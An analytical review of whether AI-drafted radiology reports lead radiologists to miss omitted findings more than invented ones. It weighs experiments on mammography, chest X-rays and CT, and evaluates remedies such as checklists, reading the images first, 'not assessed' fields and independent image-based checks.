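If a finding supplied by a draft can satisfy a radiologist's search, an all-normal draft shouldn't have this effect, because it contains no finding. A draft with an invented fracture should do less harm than one with a real effusion, because some radiologists will delete the fracture. If radiologists instead treat the draft as evidence, every draft that omits the nodule is evidence against a nodule. A radiologist who confirms the effusion has more reason to believe the rest of the draft, and one who catches the invented fracture has less.

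The third view makes no prediction about this nodule. Its defenders can accept that radiologists miss more of what a draft omits, as long as they miss fewer findings in total. To test that claim, researchers would also have to count how many radiologists in each group reported the effusion.

The decisive comparison is between the empty field and the all-normal draft. If radiologists miss the nodule equally often in both, trust in the draft is not causing many misses. If they miss it more often with the all-normal draft, a listed finding can't be the reason, because that draft lists none. Some radiologists will notice that the draft also omits the effusion and will trust it less, which makes an effect of trust harder to detect.

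Supporters of early stopping could reply that a complete normal report also gives a sense of closure. Tuddenham's original idea was that a radiologist becomes satisfied with the meaning of an image, and "normal" is a meaning too. The two views would then predict the same thing here, and early stopping would no longer depend on a listed finding.

The radiologists would also have to believe that software wrote the all-normal draft after analysing the images. If they took it for a template, the test could miss an effect that real AI drafts produce.

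In the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, a film with no CAD marks roughly resembles an all-normal draft, and a film marked only in the wrong places resembles a draft with an invented fracture. Readers with CAD did worse than readers without it, by 25 percentage points on the unmarked cancers and 13 on the wrongly marked ones. Trust in CAD would produce this order, but early stopping can't easily explain why the gap was larger on films with no marks. However, the two sets of films show different cancers, and the group with CAD may have been more cautious.

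None of these experiments tested all four conditions on the same omitted findings. Khoobi and colleagues came close to testing three, comparing free text, a form preset to normal and a form prefilled with mostly correct findings, but their study had no known omission. Their readers were about as accurate with the form preset to normal as with free text, which is slight evidence against the idea that any normal text causes misses. However, those readers knew that "none" was the form's default and not a judgement about the patient. The experiment by Acosta and colleagues had no group that started from an empty field.

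The full test would be feasible. If radiologists miss 40% of the nodules when they start from an empty field and 55% with the all-normal draft, researchers would need about 170 readings in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty radiologists could supply them by reading 36 such scans each, nine in each condition, with the conditions rotated so that nobody sees a scan twice. The number needed would be somewhat higher because readings by the same person tend to be similar.

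Most of the reading time would go to the other scans. If every draft omitted a nodule, radiologists would soon learn to look for one, so most of the drafts would have to be correct. If one scan in four has an omitted nodule, each radiologist reads 144 scans. Radiologists in the experiment by Acosta and colleagues took a median of 435 seconds per scan with a draft, and at that rate 144 scans would take more than 17 hours. The same number of chest X-rays would take less than an hour and a half at the 34 seconds that Hong's radiologists averaged without drafts. It is more practical to start with X-rays, but finding no difference there would not rule one out for CT.

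## Are missing findings caught less often than invented ones?

Critics who say that omissions survive more often than fabrications could mean two things. They may mean that a radiologist is less likely to notice a given omission than a given fabrication. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, call this weakness "omission blindness" in AI models that check clinical notes, but the term fits radiologists only if they share the weakness. Or critics may mean that signed reports contain more omissions than fabrications, which would happen even with equal catch rates if AI models leave out more findings than they invent.

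At the rates reported for the large chest X-ray study described earlier, 1,000 drafts would contain 185 omissions and 113 fabrications. If radiologists caught 40% of each, the signed reports would still contain 111 omissions and 68 fabrications. Radiologists would have to catch 63% of the omissions to reduce them to 68 as well. However, the count of false positives printed for that study implies a higher fabrication rate, at which 107 fabrications would remain, almost as many as the 111 omissions.

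### How often drafts omit and invent

It is hard to say whether omissions or inventions are more common in radiology drafts. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had a language model write the impression (the short conclusion of a report) from the findings section of 500 chest X-ray reports. A second model, GPT-5, judged that 6.6% of the sentences in the impressions had no support in the findings, and that the impressions wrongly left out 9.3% of the sentences in the findings. Because the findings sections averaged 7.9 sentences and the impressions about 4.9, these percentages work out to an average of 0.73 omissions and 0.33 unsupported sentences per impression, or roughly two omissions for every invention.

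That model was summarising text a radiologist had already written. A model that works from the images can also overlook or misread what is in them, and its ratio could be quite different. The CT model that Wang and colleagues tested left out more than it invented, whereas the CT models that Corbière and colleagues compared produced more unsupported findings than correct ones. Part of the difference may come from the developers' choices, since a model set to report only high-confidence findings will omit more and invent less.

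Error counts also depend on who reviews the notes and how strictly. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited notes that commercial software had written from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 23.1% of all errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits of such notes. The researchers then gave an AI reviewer the same candidate errors twice, and it accepted 9.3% as real errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

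The number of omissions probably depends more on the standard for counting errors than the number of invented findings does, because there is no limit to what a report could have mentioned. Radiologists can disagree about whether leaving out a 4 mm kidney cyst is an error, but an invented fracture is wrong by any standard. The claim that more omissions than invented findings remain after review may therefore be true for some models and some ways of counting, but it can't be true of drafts in general.

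### Mammograms that the AI misread

The most recent evidence that omissions do more damage comes from breast screening. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial AI software that marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. An eye tracker recorded their gaze both times.

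The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It also wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women and left the other six unmarked.

The software's omissions made readers much worse at finding cancer. Their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Its false marks on 14 healthy women apparently made readers better, since their median specificity on those women rose from 21% to 39%.

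Yet readers using the software reached the right decision on 39% of the missed cancers and on 39% of the false marks. Without it, they had recognised most of the cancers that it missed but had wrongly recalled most of the healthy women that it marked, presumably because the features that triggered the software also looked suspicious to them. So the experiment shows that missing marks changed correct decisions into wrong ones and that false marks didn't, but it doesn't show that readers catch omissions less often than fabrications.

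Recall also fell in both groups, by 32 percentage points among women whose cancers the software missed and by 18 among healthy women with false marks. If readers were more cautious about recalling anyone in the second session, that could explain about 18 of the 32 points, leaving 14 for the missing marks. This subtraction is rough because the figures are differences between medians. Every reader worked without AI first, so the design can't separate a change in caution from an effect of the software. A general change in caution should also have lowered the recall of cancers that the software marked correctly.

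Readers may also have improved on false marks because the marks came with scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A score of 35% may reassure a reader who is worried about a shadow. A draft that states "fracture of the left seventh rib" has no score to reassure readers, so they might not dismiss the finding as easily.

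The eye-tracking differences are small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. People normally fixate about three times a second, so these figures probably count only certain parts of the image. Average fixations also became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, supports the abstract, quoting the researchers on a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false prompts.

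Taib and colleagues found that when the software had missed the cancer, sensitivity fell by almost half but the rate of fixations fell by only 6%. They conclude that readers searched less. That may be so, but it seems more likely that many readers looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark, the explanation Alberdi and colleagues favoured for similar results in 2004. Readers could still have skipped a few areas that contained the cancers, since an average over the whole mammogram might not show this.

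The software was wrong about 28 of the 60 women, far more often than in routine use. If the 14 missed cancers had no marks at all, then 14 of the 20 unmarked mammograms (70%) showed cancer, compared with 26 of the 40 marked ones (65%), so the absence of a mark was, if anything, a slight sign of cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal. This difference makes it hard to say how large the effect would be in a clinic. Readers who noticed how bad the software was might also have trusted it less than they would a good product, and according to Hall, the readers had little experience with AI.

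### Chest X-rays labelled "Normal"

A draft report often describes the whole image, whereas a mark on a mammogram only flags one spot. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a draft. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each chest X-ray, and an experimenter read the result aloud over a video call. Radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. They believed the results came from several AI programs, but the researchers had made them up.

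The researchers used 90 X-rays, half of them showing a single lung cancer. They made up the AI results, labelling four of the cancers "Normal", eight of the healthy patients "Abnormal" and the other 78 X-rays correctly. Six radiologists read all 90 in four sessions at least a month apart, the first without AI. In some sessions the researchers said that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would delete it. In the last session they drew a box around the region that the AI supposedly found abnormal. They left out one radiologist, who had guessed that the experiment was about the radiologists' own behaviour.

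The researchers report error rates. The table turns them into the share of correct decisions, so that the figures with AI are catch rates.

| Correct decisions | No AI | AI result kept | AI result deleted | AI result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, AI result "Normal" | 97.3% | 67.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Healthy, AI result "Abnormal" | 48.6% | 14.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

These radiologists were about four to five times as likely to overrule a false "Normal" as a false "Abnormal", the opposite of omission blindness. Both kinds of wrong result did harm, with a loss of 18 to 30 percentage points from the false "Normal" and 29 to 35 from the false "Abnormal".

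The samples are tiny, with only 20 readings in each session (five radiologists and four cancers), and the confidence interval for the unaided miss rate runs from 0.4% to 16.0%. The cancers were also easy to find, since the radiologists caught nearly all of them without help, whereas a real draft is more likely to omit a faint nodule than an obvious one. The fixed order is a problem here too, because the radiologists always saw the boxes last, on X-rays they had already read three times.

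The task probably matters more than any of this. The researchers told the radiologists that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, and the radiologists could disagree with "Abnormal" only by not recommending a CT. Even without AI, they recommended a CT for half of the eight healthy patients. They therefore had little to lose by agreeing with a false alarm. But breast screening programmes monitor how many healthy women their readers recall, so the readers in the mammogram experiment had a reason to resist false marks.

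If readers reject invented findings because they know where to look, a box marking the location should make false alarms easy to reject. But the radiologists rejected 14.0% of false alarms without the box and 19.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Even with the box, they had to decide whether the shadow it marked was a tumour. Knowing where to look probably helps more with an invented rib fracture, where the radiologist finds an intact rib and has nothing to interpret.

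### How much the invented finding matters

Readers' ability to reject false findings varies a lot with the type of finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) that an AI system had falsely flagged, 46% of the benign microcalcifications and 21% of the benign masses. These percentages are approximate because the study's lesion counts are inconsistent, with 29 false-positive masses in a table and 42 in the text. Still, an experiment that planted calcifications could easily report a catch rate two or three times that of one that planted masses.

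The effect of false AI marks also depends on the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. In one comparison, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the software had placed false marks on them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. This could help explain why false marks did no harm in the mammogram experiment where most readers had more than a decade of practice. It fits less well with the 2023 mammogram experiment described earlier, in which a wrong category misled even very experienced radiologists.

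Readers' responses may also depend on what the software shows. Experienced mammogram readers are used to dismissing marks, because detection software has always produced many false ones. Readers seem more likely to follow a label or category, which is an overall judgement. A drafted sentence such as "fracture of the left seventh rib" falls between the two, since it names a place, like a mark, but also states a diagnosis.

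### Clinicians who edited text

In one experiment outside radiology, doctors seemed to catch omissions as often as other errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to edit 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages. According to Medical Economics, four of the replies contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one failed to address urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one described a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

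epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that only five to seven of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) adequately addressed any given one of the four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unchanged. Fox and colleagues, who study AI judges, note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and conclude that omission blindness is probably a trait of the AI models and not of reviewing in general.

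Four errors are weak evidence for that conclusion. If two of them were omissions, as the descriptions suggest, the physicians had 40 chances to catch omissions and 40 to catch factual errors. Suppose they caught 30% of the factual errors. The researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the physicians had caught as few as about 6% of the omissions. If they had caught 15%, half the rate for factual errors, the difference would probably have gone undetected.

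Noticing a gap in one of these replies also takes less searching than noticing one in a radiology draft. The patient's short message is the only source, and a physician who knows the signs of a blood clot can read it in seconds and see that the reply should have mentioned one. A radiologist may have to search 300 slices for a finding 9 mm wide. The reply about the child also gave false reassurance, which is closer to writing "no nodule" than to leaving a nodule out.

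Bedi and colleagues gave clinicians a harder task, and their result is more informative about omissions. Three clinicians compared AI summaries with the source documents, which were consultation transcripts and hospital records, and highlighted important content that the summaries had left out. In the 38 unassisted reviews, they found 50.4% of the omissions, even though they were looking for them and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. A radiologist editing a draft has not been told to look for omissions and usually has less time.

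Some of the half that clinicians missed may reflect disagreement about what matters. GPT-5 decided which sentences counted as omissions, and two clinicians who labelled a sample of the same material did not fully agree with each other (agreement was 0.85 on the hospital records and 0.72 on the consultations, where 1 is perfect). The hospital summaries left out nearly half of the source sentences, or about 56 per document. A clinician who highlighted 28 of them might reasonably have thought the other 28 could be left out.

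The experiment shows that people miss a large share of omissions even when they are looking for them with the source in front of them. It doesn't give a comparable catch rate for invented content, so it can't show whether omissions are harder to catch.

### Proofreading without the images

Researchers have measured how often radiologists catch different types of errors in reports, but mostly by asking them to proofread the text. Gertz and colleagues (2024) planted errors in reports and found that GPT-4 detected 82.7% of them, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) ran a similar test on Chinese emergency reports. Clinical experts planted 64 errors in 100 reports, including 12 omissions and eight insertions (wrong words or phrases). Twelve radiologists then looked for the errors. Their combined results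 by seniority are below.

| | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four senior radiologists | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Four attending radiologists | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Four residents | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| All twelve | 89 of 144 (62%) | 60 of 96 (63%) |

Overall, there is no difference between how often missing and invented findings are caught. The paper's text gives one resident three omissions where its table gives five, and using the text's figure would lower the total to 60%. These numbers don't prove that radiologists notice omissions, because "omission" has another meaning here.

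In this study, a typical omission is a lesion that appears in the findings section but not in the impression. One report, for example, describes fluid and thickened lining in the sinuses but concludes "Normal study". A careful reader can catch this without seeing the scan, because the two sections conflict. The equivalent in the chest CT example would be a draft that describes the 9 mm nodule in its section on the lungs but leaves it out of the conclusion. The actual draft doesn't mention the nodule anywhere, so even a careful reader couldn't catch the omission without seeing the scan.

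The omission category also includes errors that would be fabrications in a draft. The researchers define an omission by the words missing from the text, and one of their examples is a report that invents a fracture by saying "fracture" instead of "no fracture".

Proofreading studies measure a useful skill. DeepSeek-R1, the language model that the Chinese study compared with the radiologists, checked 800 unreviewed emergency reports from routine work and identified 117 real errors, of which 56 were omissions of this textual kind. But a radiologist who is good at spotting contradictions between two paragraphs may not be good at spotting findings missing from both.

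### What readers would have found on their own

A low catch rate for omissions doesn't by itself show that drafts cause radiologists to miss findings. Drafts may omit the same findings that people overlook, such as the small or uncertain cases of pneumothorax that made up most of the drafts' misses in the live test by Huang and colleagues. If radiologists who edit drafts add only a third of such findings, they might have reported only a third without a draft.

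The difficulty of the invented findings matters as well. The share of invented findings that radiologists leave in the report should be compared with how often radiologists working without the draft would report the same false finding. That baseline is close to zero for a fracture with no basis in the images, so nearly all such fractures left in the final report can be attributed to the draft. The baseline can be high for a shadow that resembles a tumour, as the results for healthy patients in the two recent experiments show.

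Three experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays include results for reading without AI for both kinds of error. The table shows the change in correct decisions when readers used the AI. For Bernstein and colleagues, it shows results from the session in which the AI result stayed on file without a box.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alberdi and colleagues (mammograms)** | | | |
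| Cancer without a mark | 46% | 21% | −25 points |
| Healthy woman with a mark | 87% | 92% | +5 |
| **Bernstein and colleagues (chest X-rays)** | | | |
| Cancer labelled "Normal" | 97.3% | 67.0% | −30 |
| Healthy patient labelled "Abnormal" | 48.6% | 14.0% | −35 |
| **Taib and colleagues (mammograms)** | | | |
| Cancer that the software missed | 71% | 39% | −32 |
| Healthy woman with a false mark | 21% | 39% | +18 |

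In the middle column, readers caught omissions far less often than false marks in the oldest experiment, far more often in the chest X-ray experiment, and equally often in the latest one. But that column alone can be misleading. In the oldest experiment, 41 of the 71 percentage points between the two catch rates were there even without the software, because the unmarked cancers were harder to read correctly than the healthy mammograms.

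The effects in the last column are more consistent. When the AI missed a cancer, readers lost between 25 and 30-odd points in every experiment, even though the cancers ranged from very hard to very easy. The effect of a false finding ranged from a gain of 18 points to a loss of 35. So the evidence that omissions do harm is stronger than the evidence that they do more harm than fabrications. Omissions appeared to do more harm than fabrications in the two mammogram experiments and slightly less in the chest X-ray experiment, and changes in readers' caution could explain part of the mammogram results.

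Percentage points can also mislead when the starting levels are so different. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists missed 31% of the cancers they would otherwise have found and misjudged 71% of the healthy patients they would have judged correctly. By this relative measure, a false "Abnormal" looks more than twice as harmful as a false "Normal", whereas in percentage points the two look about equal.

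All of these figures come from marks and labels on images that take a minute or less to read. The balance could be different for CT drafts. Omissions might do more harm because a CT scan has more to search, and fabrications might do less because some have no basis in the images. A hospital can't estimate either effect from its own records once its radiologists use drafts for every scan, because nobody there reads the same scans without one.

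## Which remedies recover missing findings?

Each view implies a different remedy, so a remedy that works is also evidence for the view behind it. If radiologists stop searching too soon, they need something that keeps them searching. If they trust the draft too much, they should read the images before it appears. People who think drafts do not increase missed findings overall would leave the workflow alone, because every remedy takes time. They might still want a second check of the images, since radiologists also miss findings without a draft.

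### Checklists and reading aloud

Tuddenham suggested a remedy for satisfaction of search. According to Adamo and colleagues, he wanted radiologists to search each film in a fixed order, such as left to right, and to learn this with an automatic scanning device. The later version of this idea is a checklist of regions to inspect.

In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (SOS is satisfaction of search), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 radiologists a printed checklist. The radiologists read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule and once without. The nodule did not make them worse at detecting the other abnormalities, but their average ROC area was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for an earlier group who had read the same X-rays while describing their search aloud. According to *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*,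 accuracy seemed to be lower even when the nodule was absent. The nodule may have caused no further drop in accuracy only because the checklist had already lowered it.

The checklist did not make radiologists more accurate, but two accounts of this result could mislead readers. The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues states that checklists "did affect" error rates, though the rest of the passage seems to call for "did not". AuntMinnie's *A checklist* quotes the researchers as concluding that a checklist fails to prevent satisfaction of search, although their abstract reports that they found no satisfaction of search effect. Of the 20 radiologists, 18 found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using one were less accurate than the others (0.64 against 0.71) and showed a larger satisfaction of search effect.

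The booklet may have been the problem, because readers had to look away from the X-ray to use it, and its order differed from the one some of them preferred. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, therefore tested a spoken checklist with 20 radiologists and 64 X-rays, but it didn't help either. Adding a nodule still made readers much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). On average, they correctly reported 21 other abnormalities without the nodule and 17 with it, while their false reports fell from 17 to 13.

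Correct reports in the spoken experiment fell throughout the search, from 7 to 6 during the first overall look, from 10 to 9 when the checklist prompted the reader, and from 4 to 3 when readers noticed something unprompted. Early stopping is a poor explanation, because someone who works through every region has not stopped searching in the ordinary sense. False reports fell too, which fits better with readers being more cautious about what to report. A checklist can direct a radiologist to the lungs, but the radiologist still has to decide whether a faint spot there is worth mentioning.

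Reading aloud, with readers describing their search as they go, has the better record. In the 2000 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, adding a nodule did not reduce ROC area when the researchers considered only reports that did not mention the nodule. The protection was incomplete, because a smaller effect remained when they counted abnormalities that a reader missed in one condition but not the other. Berbaum and colleagues later suggested that describing one's own search works better than an imposed list because it follows the order the reader would use anyway. The evidence for this is weak because it compares different readers in different years. If they are right, a draft may remove some of the benefit, because radiologists describe part of their search when they dictate findings while looking at the images, but mostly don't when they edit a draft.

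Checklists seem to work better when people are checking a machine's work for known kinds of error. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested one on software-generated radiotherapy plans. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors without it and 35 of 40 with it (p = 0.02). Trainees with the checklist found 21 of 30 errors and those without it found 21 of 40, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicists always worked without the checklist first, so practice may explain part of their gain. A missing nodule is harder to put on a checklist than a wrong setting, because "check the lungs" doesn't tell the radiologist where to look.

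### A second search

Advice to radiologists goes beyond the evidence from these experiments. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, recommend surveying the whole mammogram before concentrating on the main abnormality, then searching the whole image again. One of their patients, a 48-year-old woman, had a cancerous lump in her right breast. A later CT showed a mass in her left breast, and doctors then found a sign of it that they had overlooked on the mammogram. A second search might have found that sign, but Chotai and colleagues did not test whether second searches work. They also recommend checklists, without mentioning the experiments that found no benefit.

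The best evidence that searching longer helps is indirect. In the forest experiment by Hollingworth and colleagues, lay people who kept searching after finding an easy face missed fewer hard ones. But they chose to continue, and people who persist may differ in other ways. An experiment that made half of the participants search for ten more seconds would show whether the extra time itself helps.

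Software could also hide what the radiologist has already found. As described earlier, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen, and Adamo and colleagues suggest doing the same with abnormalities that a radiologist has marked. In the chest CT example, software could blank out the effusion once the radiologist had confirmed it. This would be risky, since fluid often lies against collapsed lung that can contain a tumour, and the radiologist needs to see both. Hiding only the confirmed line of the draft would be safer, but the effusion would stay in the images, so the memory load might hardly change.

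### Reading the images first

Telling radiologists to look at the images before the machine's output is probably not enough, since it did not fully protect the mammogram readers in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. A stricter approach would hide the draft until the radiologist had recorded the abnormalities they saw.

Pennig, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists*, used this order with older software that marked aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Three radiologists read CT scans of 104 patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Some patients had more than one aneurysm, for a total of 126. The radiologists recorded their findings, then saw the software's results and could amend their answers. Their average sensitivity rose from 88.1% to 97.1%.

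The secondary aneurysms account for most of the gain. Counting one aneurysm per patient as primary leaves 22 secondary ones, so the three radiologists had 66 chances to find a secondary aneurysm and 312 to find a primary one.

| | Secondary aneurysms missed | Primary aneurysms missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists, before seeing the software's results | 35 of 66 (53%) | 10 of 312 (3%) |
| Software alone | 3 of 22 (14%) | 15 of 104 (14%) |
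| Three radiologists, with the software's results | 5 of 66 (8%) | 6 of 312 (2%) |

The radiologists missed secondary aneurysms far more often than primary ones, while the software missed both about equally, which suggests that the secondary aneurysms were not inherently harder to detect. This looks very much like satisfaction of search, although the radiologists also knew that every scan contained at least one aneurysm, which gave them a reason to search less carefully after finding one.

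The order also protected the radiologists from the software's omissions. The software missed 18 aneurysms, 15 of them primary, but a radiologist who had already written one down had no reason to delete it just because the software hadn't marked it. The gain may partly reflect how the results were combined, however. Pennig and colleagues write that readers could amend their answers, but also that the researchers combined the readers' results with the software's detections. If they simply added the two together, the 97.1% shows what a radiologist would achieve by accepting every correct mark. The software also made 87 false marks, or 0.84 per scan, and the study does not report how many of these the radiologists accepted.

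The main objection to using this order with drafts is the time it takes. In the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, an AI draft saved a median of 138 seconds per chest CT compared with a normal template, and a full independent reading would use up some or all of that. A quicker version would ask the radiologist only for a few words per abnormality, such as "effusion, nodule", before the draft opened. Software could then flag that the draft doesn't mention the nodule. This would help radiologists who see the nodule but would otherwise dismiss it because the draft omits it. It wouldn't help those who never notice it, and some radiologists might search less carefully because they know an AI draft is coming.

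### Fields that start as "not assessed"

A form can also make omissions easier to notice by changing what an untouched field means. On the Aachen form, a radiologist who forgot about the pleura would sign a statement that it was normal. If the field started as "not assessed" and the radiologist forgot it, doctors reading the report would at least see that nobody had reported on the pleura.

Language models offer a rough parallel. In AbsenceBench, a test by Fox and colleagues, models compare a document with an edited copy. The models detected inserted text well and deleted text much worse, but improved when the researchers put a placeholder wherever text was missing. A "not assessed" field is a placeholder for a radiologist, and a form, unlike a free-text note, has a known place for each organ.

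It is unclear how well this would work with people. A radiologist who is tired of changing 20 fields to "normal" might change them all with one click, which would turn the form back into a normal template. The fields would also need to be quite specific. If the chest CT form has one field for the lungs, the radiologist can glance at them, miss a nodule, and still honestly mark the field as assessed. "Not assessed" guards against forgetting an organ but doesn't ensure a careful search of it.

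### A proofreader can't see the scan

A program that checks the signed report for errors adds no time to the radiologist's search. *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one that Yifan Peng and colleagues at Weill Cornell Medicine trained to find four kinds of error: wrong negations, confusions of left and right, wrong statements about change over time, and transcription mistakes. They ran it and GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports, and both models flagged the same error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

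None of the four kinds is a finding that the report never mentions, and a program that reads only the report can't be trained to detect such a finding. Suppose two patients have identical reports, each saying "No consolidation or mass", but only one has a 9 mm nodule. The program must give both reports the same verdict, so it either misses the nodule or raises a false alarm about the other patient. A larger model would have the same problem, because the information is not in the text.

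Comparing a report with earlier ones can help a little. If last year's report described a 6 mm nodule and this year's doesn't mention one, a program that reads both can flag the omission, and Peng hopes to extend proofreading to earlier examinations. Comparing reports still can't catch nodules that are new or that last year's radiologist also missed.

### Checking the images again

The second check has to use the images to find a new nodule. Carey's *Large radiology practice likes generative AI report tool* previewed a December 2025 conference talk about a practice that did this. Over two weeks, an AI model generated reports for 34,680 chest X-rays. A language program compared these with the radiologists' reports, and the practice sent studies with discrepancies for a second review. Of 36 studies reviewed, nine had a pneumothorax that the radiologist had missed.

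One real miss for every four reviews is a good rate, and 36 reviews in two weeks is very little work. But the model's specificity for pneumothorax was 99.3%, which implies about 240 false alarms among 34,680 X-rays, more than six times the number of studies reviewed. The practice must have used a narrower rule than sending every discrepancy for review, and the preview doesn't give it. Without that rule, we can't tell whether another hospital would get the same yield.

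The model detected only 62.4% of pneumothoraces. If it detected those that radiologists had missed at the same rate, then radiologists missed a pneumothorax in about 14 patients, and the model also missed five of these. The true number is probably higher, because a pneumothorax that a radiologist overlooks is likely to be harder for software to detect too.

The check also has to be independent of the draft. If the model that wrote the draft failed to detect the nodule, comparing its findings with the signed report will show no discrepancy. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest CTs, the draft omitted 20 of 100 nodules and the radiologists found only six of those, so the signed reports omitted 14. Running the first model again would recover none of the 14. A second model that finds 80% of nodules, and whose misses are unrelated to the first model's, would recover about 11. If the second model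 learned from similar scans and finds only half of the nodules the first model missed, it would recover seven.

### Asking for each fact in turn

A model with access to the source can still overlook what is missing from a text, depending on how it is asked. Fox and colleagues tested this with notes on medical consultations, which they first corrected against lists of facts from the transcripts. They then built 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the conversation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. Eight versions of an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note, then scored both notes in each pair.

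The judge scored the flawed note below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at.

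Their remedy splits the question into many small ones. The model first lists the facts the transcript establishes, then checks whether each is in the note. A pipeline that did this in separate steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes. A single prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Having a list of facts produced about a third of the improvement, and requiring a definite verdict on each produced the rest.

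These rates are still low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The pipeline would correctly flag 25 notes and wrongly flag 24, while the single prompt would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 56. Both miss most of the omissions, and both fail when the note repeats the missing fact elsewhere. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, lists an address at the company Composo, and the physician who sided with the pipeline on all ten disputed notes was one of the paper's authors. The method also looks weaker for radiology than for conversations, because a transcript states its facts in words, whereas a nodule must first be detected in the scan.

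*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different part of the problem, which is deciding what belongs on the list. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in the summary. For a new patient, the software takes the 100 sentences it ranks highest and checks whether the AI-written summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions in each of 25 summaries, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten. The average was 3.3 for a pipeline that used a language model to judge importance. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

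A radiology version could learn from old reports which findings radiologists usually mention. It would also learn their omissions, since a type of nodule that radiologists tend to overlook would rarely appear in those reports. A list that experts write in advance avoids this, but it can only contain findings they thought of.

### A fixed list for the chest CT

For the chest CT example, the experts might list 20 findings, including nodules of 6 mm or more, effusions, pneumothorax, enlarged lymph nodes and rib fractures. After the radiologist finishes editing but before signing, an image model that had no part in the draft would mark each finding as present or absent and locate those present. Software would then compare these results with the report. It would find that the report omits the nodule and show the radiologist the slices where the model detected it. It would also find that the model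 marked rib fractures as absent while the report includes the invented one, unless the radiologist had already deleted it.

The list needs a separate entry for nodules. If the software checked only for contradictions, it would pass "No consolidation or mass" for a patient with a nodule, because the statement is literally true. Checking each entry against the report catches the error whether the draft omits the nodule or wrongly rules it out.

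False alarms are the main drawback, and their number grows with the length of the list. The table assumes 20 findings, independent errors and 30 seconds for the radiologist to dismiss each false alarm.

| False alarm rate for each finding | False alarms per scan | Scans with at least one | Extra time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 30 seconds |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 6 seconds |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 2% | Under 1 second |

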